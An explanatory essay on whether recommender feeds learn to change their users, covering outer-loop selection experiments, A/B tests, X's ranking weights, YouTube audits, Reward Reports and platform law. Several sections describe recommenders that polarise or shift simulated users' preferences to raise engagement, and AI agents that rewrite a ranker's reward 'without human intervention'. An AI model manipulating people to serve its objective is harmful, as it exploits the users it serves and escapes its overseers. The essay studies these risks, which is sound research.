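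The failures arise because selection favours learners whose earlier actions have improved their own environment. At the end of an interval, a steady cooperator earns 0 and a steady defector earns −½, so the method tends to copy the cooperator. No learner has to discover that cooperation leads to higher rewards. Failure was more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals, which allowed more rounds of copying. The agents also learned to cooperate when the outer loop was instead a policy gradient method rewarded for the total over several rounds.

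A discount factor of 0 did not always produce myopic behaviour, even without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning program with this setting learned to cooperate most of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous action, its records mostly showed it cooperating after it had just cooperated, for a reward of 0, or defecting after it had just defected, for a reward of −½. Those records made cooperating look about as good as defecting. This happened only with a particular starting state and an artificial first memory, so the result shows that such failures are possible but is little evidence of how common they are.

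The researchers also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment. The benefits of cooperating then go to whichever learner gets that copy next, so cooperating no longer helps a learner survive selection. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

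### A simulated news feed

To see what selection might do to a recommender, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network trained by ordinary supervised learning to predict the click.

The researchers programmed the simulated users to change. Showing an article to one type of user always increases that type's interest in similar articles. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. The users would therefore change under any recommender, and the experiment could only measure whether selection made them change more.

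Each trial ran 20 recommenders in parallel. In the version with population-based training, the least accurate recommenders received copies of the most accurate ones' parameters every ten steps. The researchers left out the random changes to settings, so selection acted only on what the networks had learned. Over 20 trials, selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users change faster, and users' interests change both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left on the feed.

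An accurate recommender might change users more simply because it is accurate, so the study also compared recommenders with equal accuracy. Selection was associated with more change in users above 60% accuracy and less change at low accuracy. The overall pattern held only if the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

Context swapping worked in two tiny tests but failed in the feed, a slightly more realistic setting. It did not noticeably reduce the speed or size of the changes that came with selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. The 20 simulated populations drift apart, so a recommender that has adapted to one of them may make poor predictions for the next. Context swapping had not yet been tried on real people.

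### A/B tests as selection

The most common outer loop at companies is probably the A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a feed and compares the results. The length of the test determines which effects it can reward. Suppose users click on 30% of the items that version A shows. Version B's click rate starts 2 percentage points lower, but after a week with it, users become 6 points more likely to click on any item. A one-week test would favor A, while a month-long test would favor B.

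| Period | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 30% | 28% |
| Weeks 2 to 4 | 30% | 34% |
| Average over four weeks | 30% | 32.5% |

A would win a one-week test, and B would win a four-week test. Both versions might use the same myopic click predictor and differ only in the weight on replies. Neither test can distinguish a version that makes people more compulsive from one that earns their trust, since both could produce the same results.

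If the company reassigned everyone at random each day, the two versions would serve equally changed users, and A would win by 2 points however long the test ran. Daily reassignment would be a form of context swapping. But companies need to keep people in the same group to measure retention, which also lets a version benefit from the changes it causes in users.

Large tests weaken the objection about noise. With a million people in each group and about 60% of them still active after four weeks, the standard error of the difference in retention is about 0.07 percentage points. A real effect of 0.2 points would usually be detectable, even if it was too small to notice in one person's behaviour. The objection about easier gains is harder to answer, because versions that only match people with better posts may win most tests.

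A/B testing also differs from population-based training in what it passes on. The company might deploy the winning model with its learned parameters, but the next retraining usually refits them to data from all users. After that, only the change in settings remains, such as a new weight or training label. In Krueger and colleagues' feed, selection acted every ten steps, directly on the parameters that had caused the shift in users.

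A testing programme can shape a model only coarsely because it conveys little information. Choosing the best of 20 versions every month conveys at most 12 × log₂ 20, or about 52 bits a year. That is enough to set about five weights to three digits each, but not to determine the millions of parameters in a ranker. Still, a few weights can reorder a whole feed, so a company could increase the anger in its feed by changing the weight on replies, even if no model has learned to provoke people.

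### Automatic outer loops

YouTube has automated much of this work. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe AI agents, built on Google's Gemini models, that propose changes to a video ranker, write the code, train the new versions and test them on live users. The system solves two nested problems:

θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(D; θ, Φ)

Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

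Here θ is the ranker's parameters, D is the logs, and L is the training loss. The configuration Φ includes the model's structure, its optimiser and the definition of its reward. M is the measures of long-term satisfaction that the company wants to improve, and the constraint G(Φ) ≤ C limits quantities such as training cost.

One agent runs every five minutes, proposing candidates and scoring them on logged data. Another runs once a day, choosing candidates for live experiments and stopping unpromising ones. Live results can take days or weeks to arrive, and both agents read them in a shared journal of past trials. The agents can also rewrite the reward. In an example from the paper, an agent might find in the logs that people watch shared videos for longer, then base a new reward on that finding. YouTube has released several of the resulting changes to its users.

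This system has more ways to reward changes in users than a simple A/B test. The ranker already uses a value-based form of reinforcement learning that looks ahead within a session, and the outer loop evaluates it over a longer period. The agents can also pass on far more information than a choice among 20 versions, because they can read detailed results and write new code. But the outer loop selects configurations, while the parameters are fitted to logs, so it lacks the direct copying that drove the results in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. Wang and colleagues report gains in YouTube's metrics but don't show how much came from better matching and how much from changing users.

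*EvoRec* (2026) proposes a similar loop in which four agents keep revising a recommender "without human intervention". They store each hypothesis, code change and evaluation result in a lasting memory and use it to plan the next round. Whether such a loop can reward changes in users depends on where its evaluation results come from. Selecting revisions by their results on live users may reveal the incentive to change users, but selecting them on old logs keeps it hidden, because a new model can't change choices people have already made.

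### X's weights from August to December 2026

Platforms often adjust their ranking weights. Twitter updated its published weights soon after it first released its code in 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* X has now published enough versions for readers to follow one weight over several months.

| Date in 2026 | Weight on a predicted "Not interested" | Change |
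|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | |
| Late September | −47.52 | +10% |
| Mid-October | −52.272 | +10% |
| Early November | −53.07 | +1.5% |
| Early December | −55.72 | +5% |

The increases of exactly 10% suggest that X tested a version with a round increase and kept it. A program that searched in fixed steps could have produced the same increases, so the numbers alone don't establish whether a person or a program chose them.

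The table also gives a misleading impression of how X's priorities changed. Doubling every weight in a weighted sum leaves the order of the posts unchanged, so the ratios between weights matter more than their sizes. Over the same months, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. One predicted "Not interested" cancelled 86.4 predicted likes in August but only 78.7 in December, so the penalty became weaker relative to a like. The weight on copying a post's link stayed at 20, so it fell from 40 times the weight on a like to about 28 times.

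Some changes at X clearly came from people who were trying to fix a problem. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026, X boosted people's replies in their friends' comment sections. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, on another change from that month. Staff knew that replying angrily to a post caused people to see more posts like it, so they multiplied the value of a predicted reply by 15 if the post came from a friend. Bier says this cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

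In this case, the outer loop worked against an effect of the engagement formula, because the people in it could act on a concern that the ranker's training did not include. An automatic search for the weights that produce the most replies might have moved them in the opposite direction. Staff also have to respond to people who adapt to the formula. By December, X's code included labels for posts that fish for replies and a rule giving no points for predicted replies to those posts, although a switch that would confirm the rule was active isn't public.

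### Short and long horizons on the same users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders on identical simulated users. They trained both with the same policy gradient method, so the two differed in horizon but not in type of algorithm.

In this simulation, a user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and everyone starts near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. Users also gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. The team measured how engaging users found the items they chose, then asked how engaging the same items would have been to users who had kept their initial preferences or whose preferences had developed under a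 random feed.

| Total engagement, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items people chose would have been worth nothing to them under their initial preferences. It shifted their preferences away from that starting point and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender, with its short horizon, shifted preferences in the same direction but much less strongly. Penalising the long-horizon recommender for shifts away from the two comparison points kept it much closer to what people originally wanted, but reduced its engagement by 30%.

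Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to change people, and they warn that real settings may lack this property. Their results therefore don't show how large the effect would be in a real feed. Their method may be more useful, because a company could use it to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. YouTube's agents already work under limits on how far certain metrics may move, and estimated preference change could be limited in the same way.

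Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a similar result with political content. Their Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations so that its later ones would succeed more reliably. It did this without any information about users' opinions, by learning that certain early posts led to more clicks afterwards. Kasirzadeh and Evans also criticise Krueger and colleagues for using small networks and population-based training, which they consider unlike the deep reinforcement learning in modern recommenders. That criticism is fair for systems that already count later reward, but a supervised network inside an outer loop is arguably a closer model of the many feeds that still rely on click predictors.

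### Would the system act differently?

Claiming that a system changes users because doing so serves its objective requires a way to tell a purpose from a side effect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test. An agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right goes right, but if someone moves the cheese to the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it goes left. A rock that happens to block a pipe may reduce the flow of water perfectly, but it won't adjust if the pipe gets wider.

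Whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether one includes the process that made it. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its design process passes the test. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a reinforcement learner as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

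Two versions of the test are useful for a feed. One changes people's immediate reaction to an item. The other makes an item reduce clicks now but raise them later, like item Q in the earlier ten-session example.

| System | Adapts if immediate reactions change | Gives up clicks now to gain clicks later |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker with frozen weights | No | No |
| Pipeline retrained on immediate clicks | Yes, at the next retraining | No, except by accident |
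| The same pipeline with a four-week A/B test around it | Yes | Yes, if one of the tested versions does so |

The frozen ranker's rule stays the same however people react. If the company retrains the pipeline, the rule changes in response to people's reactions, so the pipeline is an agent with respect to immediate clicks. The retrained pipeline would still reject item Q, however much Q increased later clicks. An outer loop can change that by keeping a version of the pipeline that shows Q, even though no component has estimated Q's long-term value.

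Judging the components separately can hide this kind of agency. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. If one models only the critic as an agent, the system seems to have no incentive to influence the world, because the critic's only objective is accuracy. The incentive appears when one treats the two as a single system. A ranker and the rule that shows its top item are related much like the critic and actor, so the ranker's purely predictive training doesn't determine what the pair will do.

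Kenton and colleagues also apply their test to a proposed safeguard, which rewards a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks, so that changing the real user would not increase its reward. But companies often train such models on past clicks. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the click data would change, then the user model, and finally the recommendations. By the causal test, the recommender might then still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

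This reasoning could also cover a myopic feed that only keeps up with changing tastes. If watching cooking videos makes people like cooking more, a retrained feed will show them more cooking, and it would have behaved differently if the videos had no such effect. But it never showed videos that would get fewer clicks in order to create that interest. Asking whether a system would give up clicks now is a stricter test than Kenton and colleagues' definition, and closer to what Russell's argument requires.

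X may pass the test mostly because of its staff. They changed the value of replies after learning what angry replies were doing, so the feed and the staff together adapt to long-term effects. A thermostat and its designers pass for the same reason. Passing doesn't show that the software has its own goal, or whether the staff want more engagement or less anger.

### Evidence from real platforms

The study reported by 404 Media followed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to reflect their stated values, but posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to influence the feed disproportionately. People, especially Democrats, often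 replied to posts they disagreed with, and the feed then showed them more such posts.

The researchers call this a runaway feedback loop, and Bier's account of angry replies supports their explanation. But the study was observational, and it mainly shows a feed adapting to people's behaviour. It doesn't show that the feed changed their values, or that any part of X selected posts because they would have that effect. A myopic ranker with a large weight on replies could produce the same pattern.

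*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides better evidence about cause and effect, from a large randomised field experiment on a platform's temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from the new behaviour. It then showed them different categories of content, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers used changes in exposure, category mix and conversion rates to distinguish the recommender's adaptation from simple persuasion or novelty. A temporary change in behaviour can thus lead to a lasting change in a real feed, although here the campaign, not the recommender, caused the initial change in behaviour.

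Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and neither of these later studies measures it directly. A more direct experiment would randomly assign new users to a myopic or a long-horizon feed for several months, then clear their histories and give everyone the same feed. If the two groups still chose different things, the feeds would have changed the users and not just the recommendations. The result would support Russell's claim only if the long-horizon group had also become easier to satisfy with the posts the platform profits from showing.

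## Using the label in incident claims, documentation and law

People who blame a feed for some harm usually have a cause in mind, such as a training method, a system that keeps reinforcing its own choices, or the staff who set the rules. Each claim needs different evidence. A third position in the dispute over labels is therefore that whether to classify the components or the whole loop depends on the claim.

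A claim that a policy gradient method caused a harm depends on how a component is classified. Anyone making it has to show that the pipeline contained such a component at the time and that a different method in its place would have done less harm. A claim that the harm came from a system that learns from its own influence depends on how the whole system is classified, and it can be true even if every model in the pipeline is supervised, provided that the results of earlier choices changed later ones.

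A claim that rules or staff decisions caused an incident does not depend on how the system's learning is classified. In 2018, Facebook began to rank posts by a score called "meaningful social interactions". Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that staff set the score's weights by hand and adjusted the score for how close two people were, to favour friends and family over brands. Posts that provoked outrage gained reach instead. An investigator can examine the choice of weights without deciding what kind of learner Facebook was running.

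Narayanan also objects to blaming only the algorithm or only its users, because he thinks many of these effects come from the two together. Likewise, several of the claims above can be true of the same incident.

### The New York Times account of "Reinforce"

The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) profiled Caleb Cain, a college dropout in West Virginia who spent years watching far-right videos. It described Reinforce, a YouTube algorithm that used reinforcement learning, as "a kind of long-term addiction machine". Part of the evidence was a conference talk by Minmin Chen of Google Brain, the lead author of the paper on YouTube's REINFORCE candidate generator. According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019), the video of the talk had fewer than a thousand views, and the reporter, Kevin Roose, asked experts to explain its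 technical language in everyday terms.

Chen called the algorithm YouTube's most successful launch in two years and credited it with raising views across the site by nearly 1%. She also said it could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. A YouTube spokesman confirmed the company used reinforcement learning but disputed that the launch was its most successful. He said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by countering a bias towards popular videos.

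Both descriptions fit the component, because its off-policy correction counters that bias and its reward includes later viewing. But it was only one of several candidate generators. The 1% gain doesn't show how much influence it had, since a generator could replace many of the videos people watch while barely changing how much they watch in total.

The dates make Reinforce an unlikely cause of Cain's radicalisation. In late 2014, YouTube recommended Cain a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a talk show host with far-right politics, and the article calls Cain's transformation complete by November 8, 2016. The article doesn't say when Reinforce launched, but if it was the best launch in the two years before February 2019, it probably went live in 2017 or 2018. In 2018, left-wing videos began to appear in Cain's recommendations, and he later turned against the far right. The dates don't rule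 out an effect on people who found videos like Molyneux's later.

The rest of the system could have done much of what Cain described without a model that values later viewing. In March 2012, YouTube's engineers changed the algorithm to give more weight to watch time than to views. A month later, the company let all creators earn money from advertisements. If people who finish Molyneux's self-help videos also tend to finish his political ones, a supervised model that predicts watch time would recommend the political videos to the next self-help viewer. Once that viewer watches a few, the model uses their history to recommend similar channels. Retraining adds their viewing to the data, and creators learn which videos earn money.

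This explanation is plausible but unproven. Cain gave the newspaper a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches, which shows what he watched and searched for but not what YouTube recommended to him at each step. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists the case as "YouTube Recommendations Implicated in Political Radicalization of User". The evidence supports naming the system, as this title does, but not a training method.

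### What later audits of YouTube found

Mark Ledwich, a software engineer, published objections to the story in December 2019. In *Algorithmic Extremism*, he and Anna Zaitsev reported that YouTube's recommendations favoured mainstream channels and steered viewers away from extremist ones. But they collected recommendations without any watch history, so their data don't show what the system offers someone like Cain. They also collected the data after January 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce the spread of "borderline" videos. Other research from this period suggested the opposite. *Systematic review* found seven studies of pathways to extremist content on YouTube, six of which implicated the recommender.

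Later audits used accounts with watch histories. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. Each was trained on 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum and then followed a trail of "up next" recommendations. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average video on the very-right accounts' trails moved only from 0.77 to 0.79. Recommendations from conspiratorial, extremist and similar channels became more common along the trail but never exceeded 2.5%, yet over 32% of the accounts encountered at least one. A small share can reach many people because the chances accumulate. With a 2.5% chance at each of 20 independent steps, the chance of at least one such recommendation is about 40%.

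Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the recommender's effect from the user's own choices. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One then continued with the next 60 videos that the person had watched, while the others followed fixed rules, such as always taking the top recommendation. The difference estimates the person's own contribution:

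preference = partisanship of the real path − partisanship of the rule-based path

On average, the videos shown to the rule-based bots were less partisan than those the real users had watched, and the gap was largest for heavy viewers of far-right content. This is compatible with the sock puppet results, because a feed can recommend mostly right-wing videos to a right-wing viewer and still be more moderate than that viewer's own choices.

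People's subscriptions also mattered. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. Of those who didn't subscribe to any "alternative" or extremist channel, only 3% watched a video from one because YouTube recommended it. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. The paper calls its count of rabbit holes a lower bound and notes that susceptible people may have been radicalised before 2019.

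Other work examined causes outside the recommender. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, compared the viewing of 52 Americans whose views became more extreme over a year with that of 286 whose views stayed about the same. Channels popular with the first group used 39.8% more angry language. Over time, channels' output influenced viewing more than viewing influenced output, although for anger the influence ran both ways in the first group. Creators also respond to what the algorithm rewards, so the study doesn't fully separate their influence from the recommender's. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found that brief exposure to slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions, but Cain watched for years.

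None of these audits identified which component produced a recommendation. If the REINFORCE generator was still running, the moderating effect that Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured came from a pipeline that included reinforcement learning. In that case, knowing that a pipeline includes such a component wouldn't be enough to predict that its feed radicalises people.

### Finding a cause by switching parts off

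A company could test the three kinds of claim directly. It would choose a measure of the harm, such as the share of recommendations that come from channels known for harassment. It would randomly assign new users to versions of the feed that differ in one respect, and keep a separate log for each version so that no version trains on another's data. The table shows invented results.

| Version of the feed | Harmful share in week 1 | Harmful share in week 4 |
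|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 10% |
| Supervised generator in place of the policy gradient one | 7.8% | 9.7% |
| Retraining frozen | 8% | 8% |
| Exploration removed | 8% | 10% |
| Weight on replies halved | 4% | 5% |

In this example, exploration and the generator's training method hardly matter. The rise from 8% to 10% depends on retraining. But most of the harm was already present in the first week, and half of it disappears when staff lower one weight. The best-supported claim is that a staff decision caused much of the harm and that retraining made it worse.

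To freeze the loop properly, the company must also freeze stored statistics such as each post's like rate. Freezing also stops the feed from adapting to outside events. If an election made harassment more popular everywhere, a retrained feed would follow the trend even if it had done nothing to cause it. To separate outside events from the feed's own influence, the company could retrain another version only on reactions to a feed that this version doesn't control. If the share still rose to 10%, outside events would be the likelier cause.

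A component could have caused a harm even if the harm continues after the company switches the component off. Its earlier choices remain in the logs that trained the other models, and people keep any tastes they acquired from it. The company can reduce these lingering effects by testing on new users and by retraining the other models on data collected without the component. The effects of exploration can also persist after it is switched off, because a ranker keeps what it learned from earlier exploration traffic.

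Changing one part at a time can also miss overlapping causes, such as two generators that suggest the same harmful videos, so the company should also test changes in combination. A change's effect may not be proportional to its size either, so the effects of separate changes may not add up to the whole harm. In a simulation by Narayanan, reducing people's chance of seeing a post by 10% barely changed how far it spread, but a 20% reduction cut its reach to a tenth.

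### Which tests outsiders can run

Outsiders can test someone else's platform by controlling the user, although they can't replace a generator, freeze retraining or remove exploration. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used bots without any history to study YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Each bot opened a random news video, let autoplay choose four more, and recorded 20 recommendations at each step. This method tests the output of the whole pipeline for a new user.

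Bots can also show how a feed reacts to a change in someone's history. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues switched bots from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations nearly vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but some remained on the homepage after 90. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, so the experiment probably measured the effect of new inputs, not of retraining. Outsiders can also clear an account's history and check whether the recommendations reset.

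When a company publishes its code, as X does, outsiders can change the hand-set weights and see how this reorders some example posts. They can also look for sudden changes around the date of a known launch, although those changes may have other causes.

Even these limited tests depend on access. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that studies of YouTube multiplied because its programming interface had functions that made the studies possible, and that YouTube no longer offers those functions. Past incidents are even harder to test. Hosseinmardi and colleagues believe it is impossible to recreate YouTube as it was before the 2019 changes, so they limit their conclusions to the later period. A company could make it possible to test past incidents by keeping dated copies of its models, settings and logs.

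### Reward Reports

In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues proposed a form of documentation, the Reward Report, that would preserve some of this information. It describes what a deployed system optimises, whom it affects, how its makers test it and how it changes. The makers update the report's changelog as they learn about the system's effects. The proposal also covers systems that engineers don't call reinforcement learning, because companies that keep deploying and adjusting models can be doing what the white paper calls "human-driven RL".

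In the template, a company states how often it retrains each component and why it chose that frequency. It also lists the measures that designers use to tune the system but leave out of its reward. If a ranker is trained on clicks but designers select versions of it that raise weekly return rates, this list would reveal that outer loop.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. They classify its model as static and supervised, with a horizon of one step, but say that because of its long history of retraining, one can interpret it as a reinforcement learning system. In the version they document, the site ranks films by

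0.9 × rank of predicted rating + 0.1 × rank of recent popularity

Both ranks run from 0 to 1, and popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past ten days. A film with ranks of 0.95 and 0.2 scores 0.875, so it appears below one with ranks of 0.90 and 0.9, which scores 0.90. The popularity term creates its own small loop, because a film that appears higher may get more ratings and rise further, even if nobody retrains the model.

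The report on MovieLens also records that the effects of the site's own recommendations are hard to detect, because people often rate films long after watching them and the log contains only the date of the rating. Gilbert and colleagues consider the short horizon appropriate, since the site doesn't aim to change what people watch in general. A component label of "supervised" would be correct for MovieLens but would leave out the retraining, the popularity loop and the missing viewing dates.

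### Laws that define feeds by what they do

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, defines a recommender system by its function, as any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information to people or to determine the order or prominence of that information. A supervised ranker, a bandit and a hand-written formula all qualify. If the definition required reinforcement learning, it would exclude X's feed under its August 2026 defaults and most other feeds that rank posts with click predictors.

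The act also gives outsiders some of the access they would otherwise lack. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, and researchers can compare this version with the personalised one. Approved researchers can request internal data to study risks to society, and regulators can require a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them.

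The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to labelling the whole system. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, which the law calls feedback loops. The rule doesn't mention reinforcement learning. It would plausibly cover a supervised model that shows engineering jobs mostly to men, records who clicks and retrains on the results. A test based on the training method would miss it. It is less clear whether a system "continues to learn" if engineers review and release each new version by hand.

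Article 15 doesn't apply to most social feeds, because the act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and credit. The list includes systems that target job advertisements and systems intended to influence how people vote. The European Parliament wanted to add the recommenders of the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out. Under the original act, the duties for the listed uses would begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

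New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from providing "addictive feeds" to minors without a parent's consent. The law mainly defines these as feeds that select or rank users' posts based on information associated with the user or their device, with exceptions for things like searches and accounts the user has asked to see. A feed that uses a hand-written rule to show more videos on topics a child has watched could therefore count. A definition based on reinforcement learning would not cover that feed or one that ranks posts by predicted clicks.

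Legal definitions based on what a system does are easier to apply, because a regulator can decide whether the law covers a feed without knowing how the company trained its models. But they treat a model that predicts only immediate clicks the same as one trained to bring children back next week, although the two carry different risks and may need different remedies.
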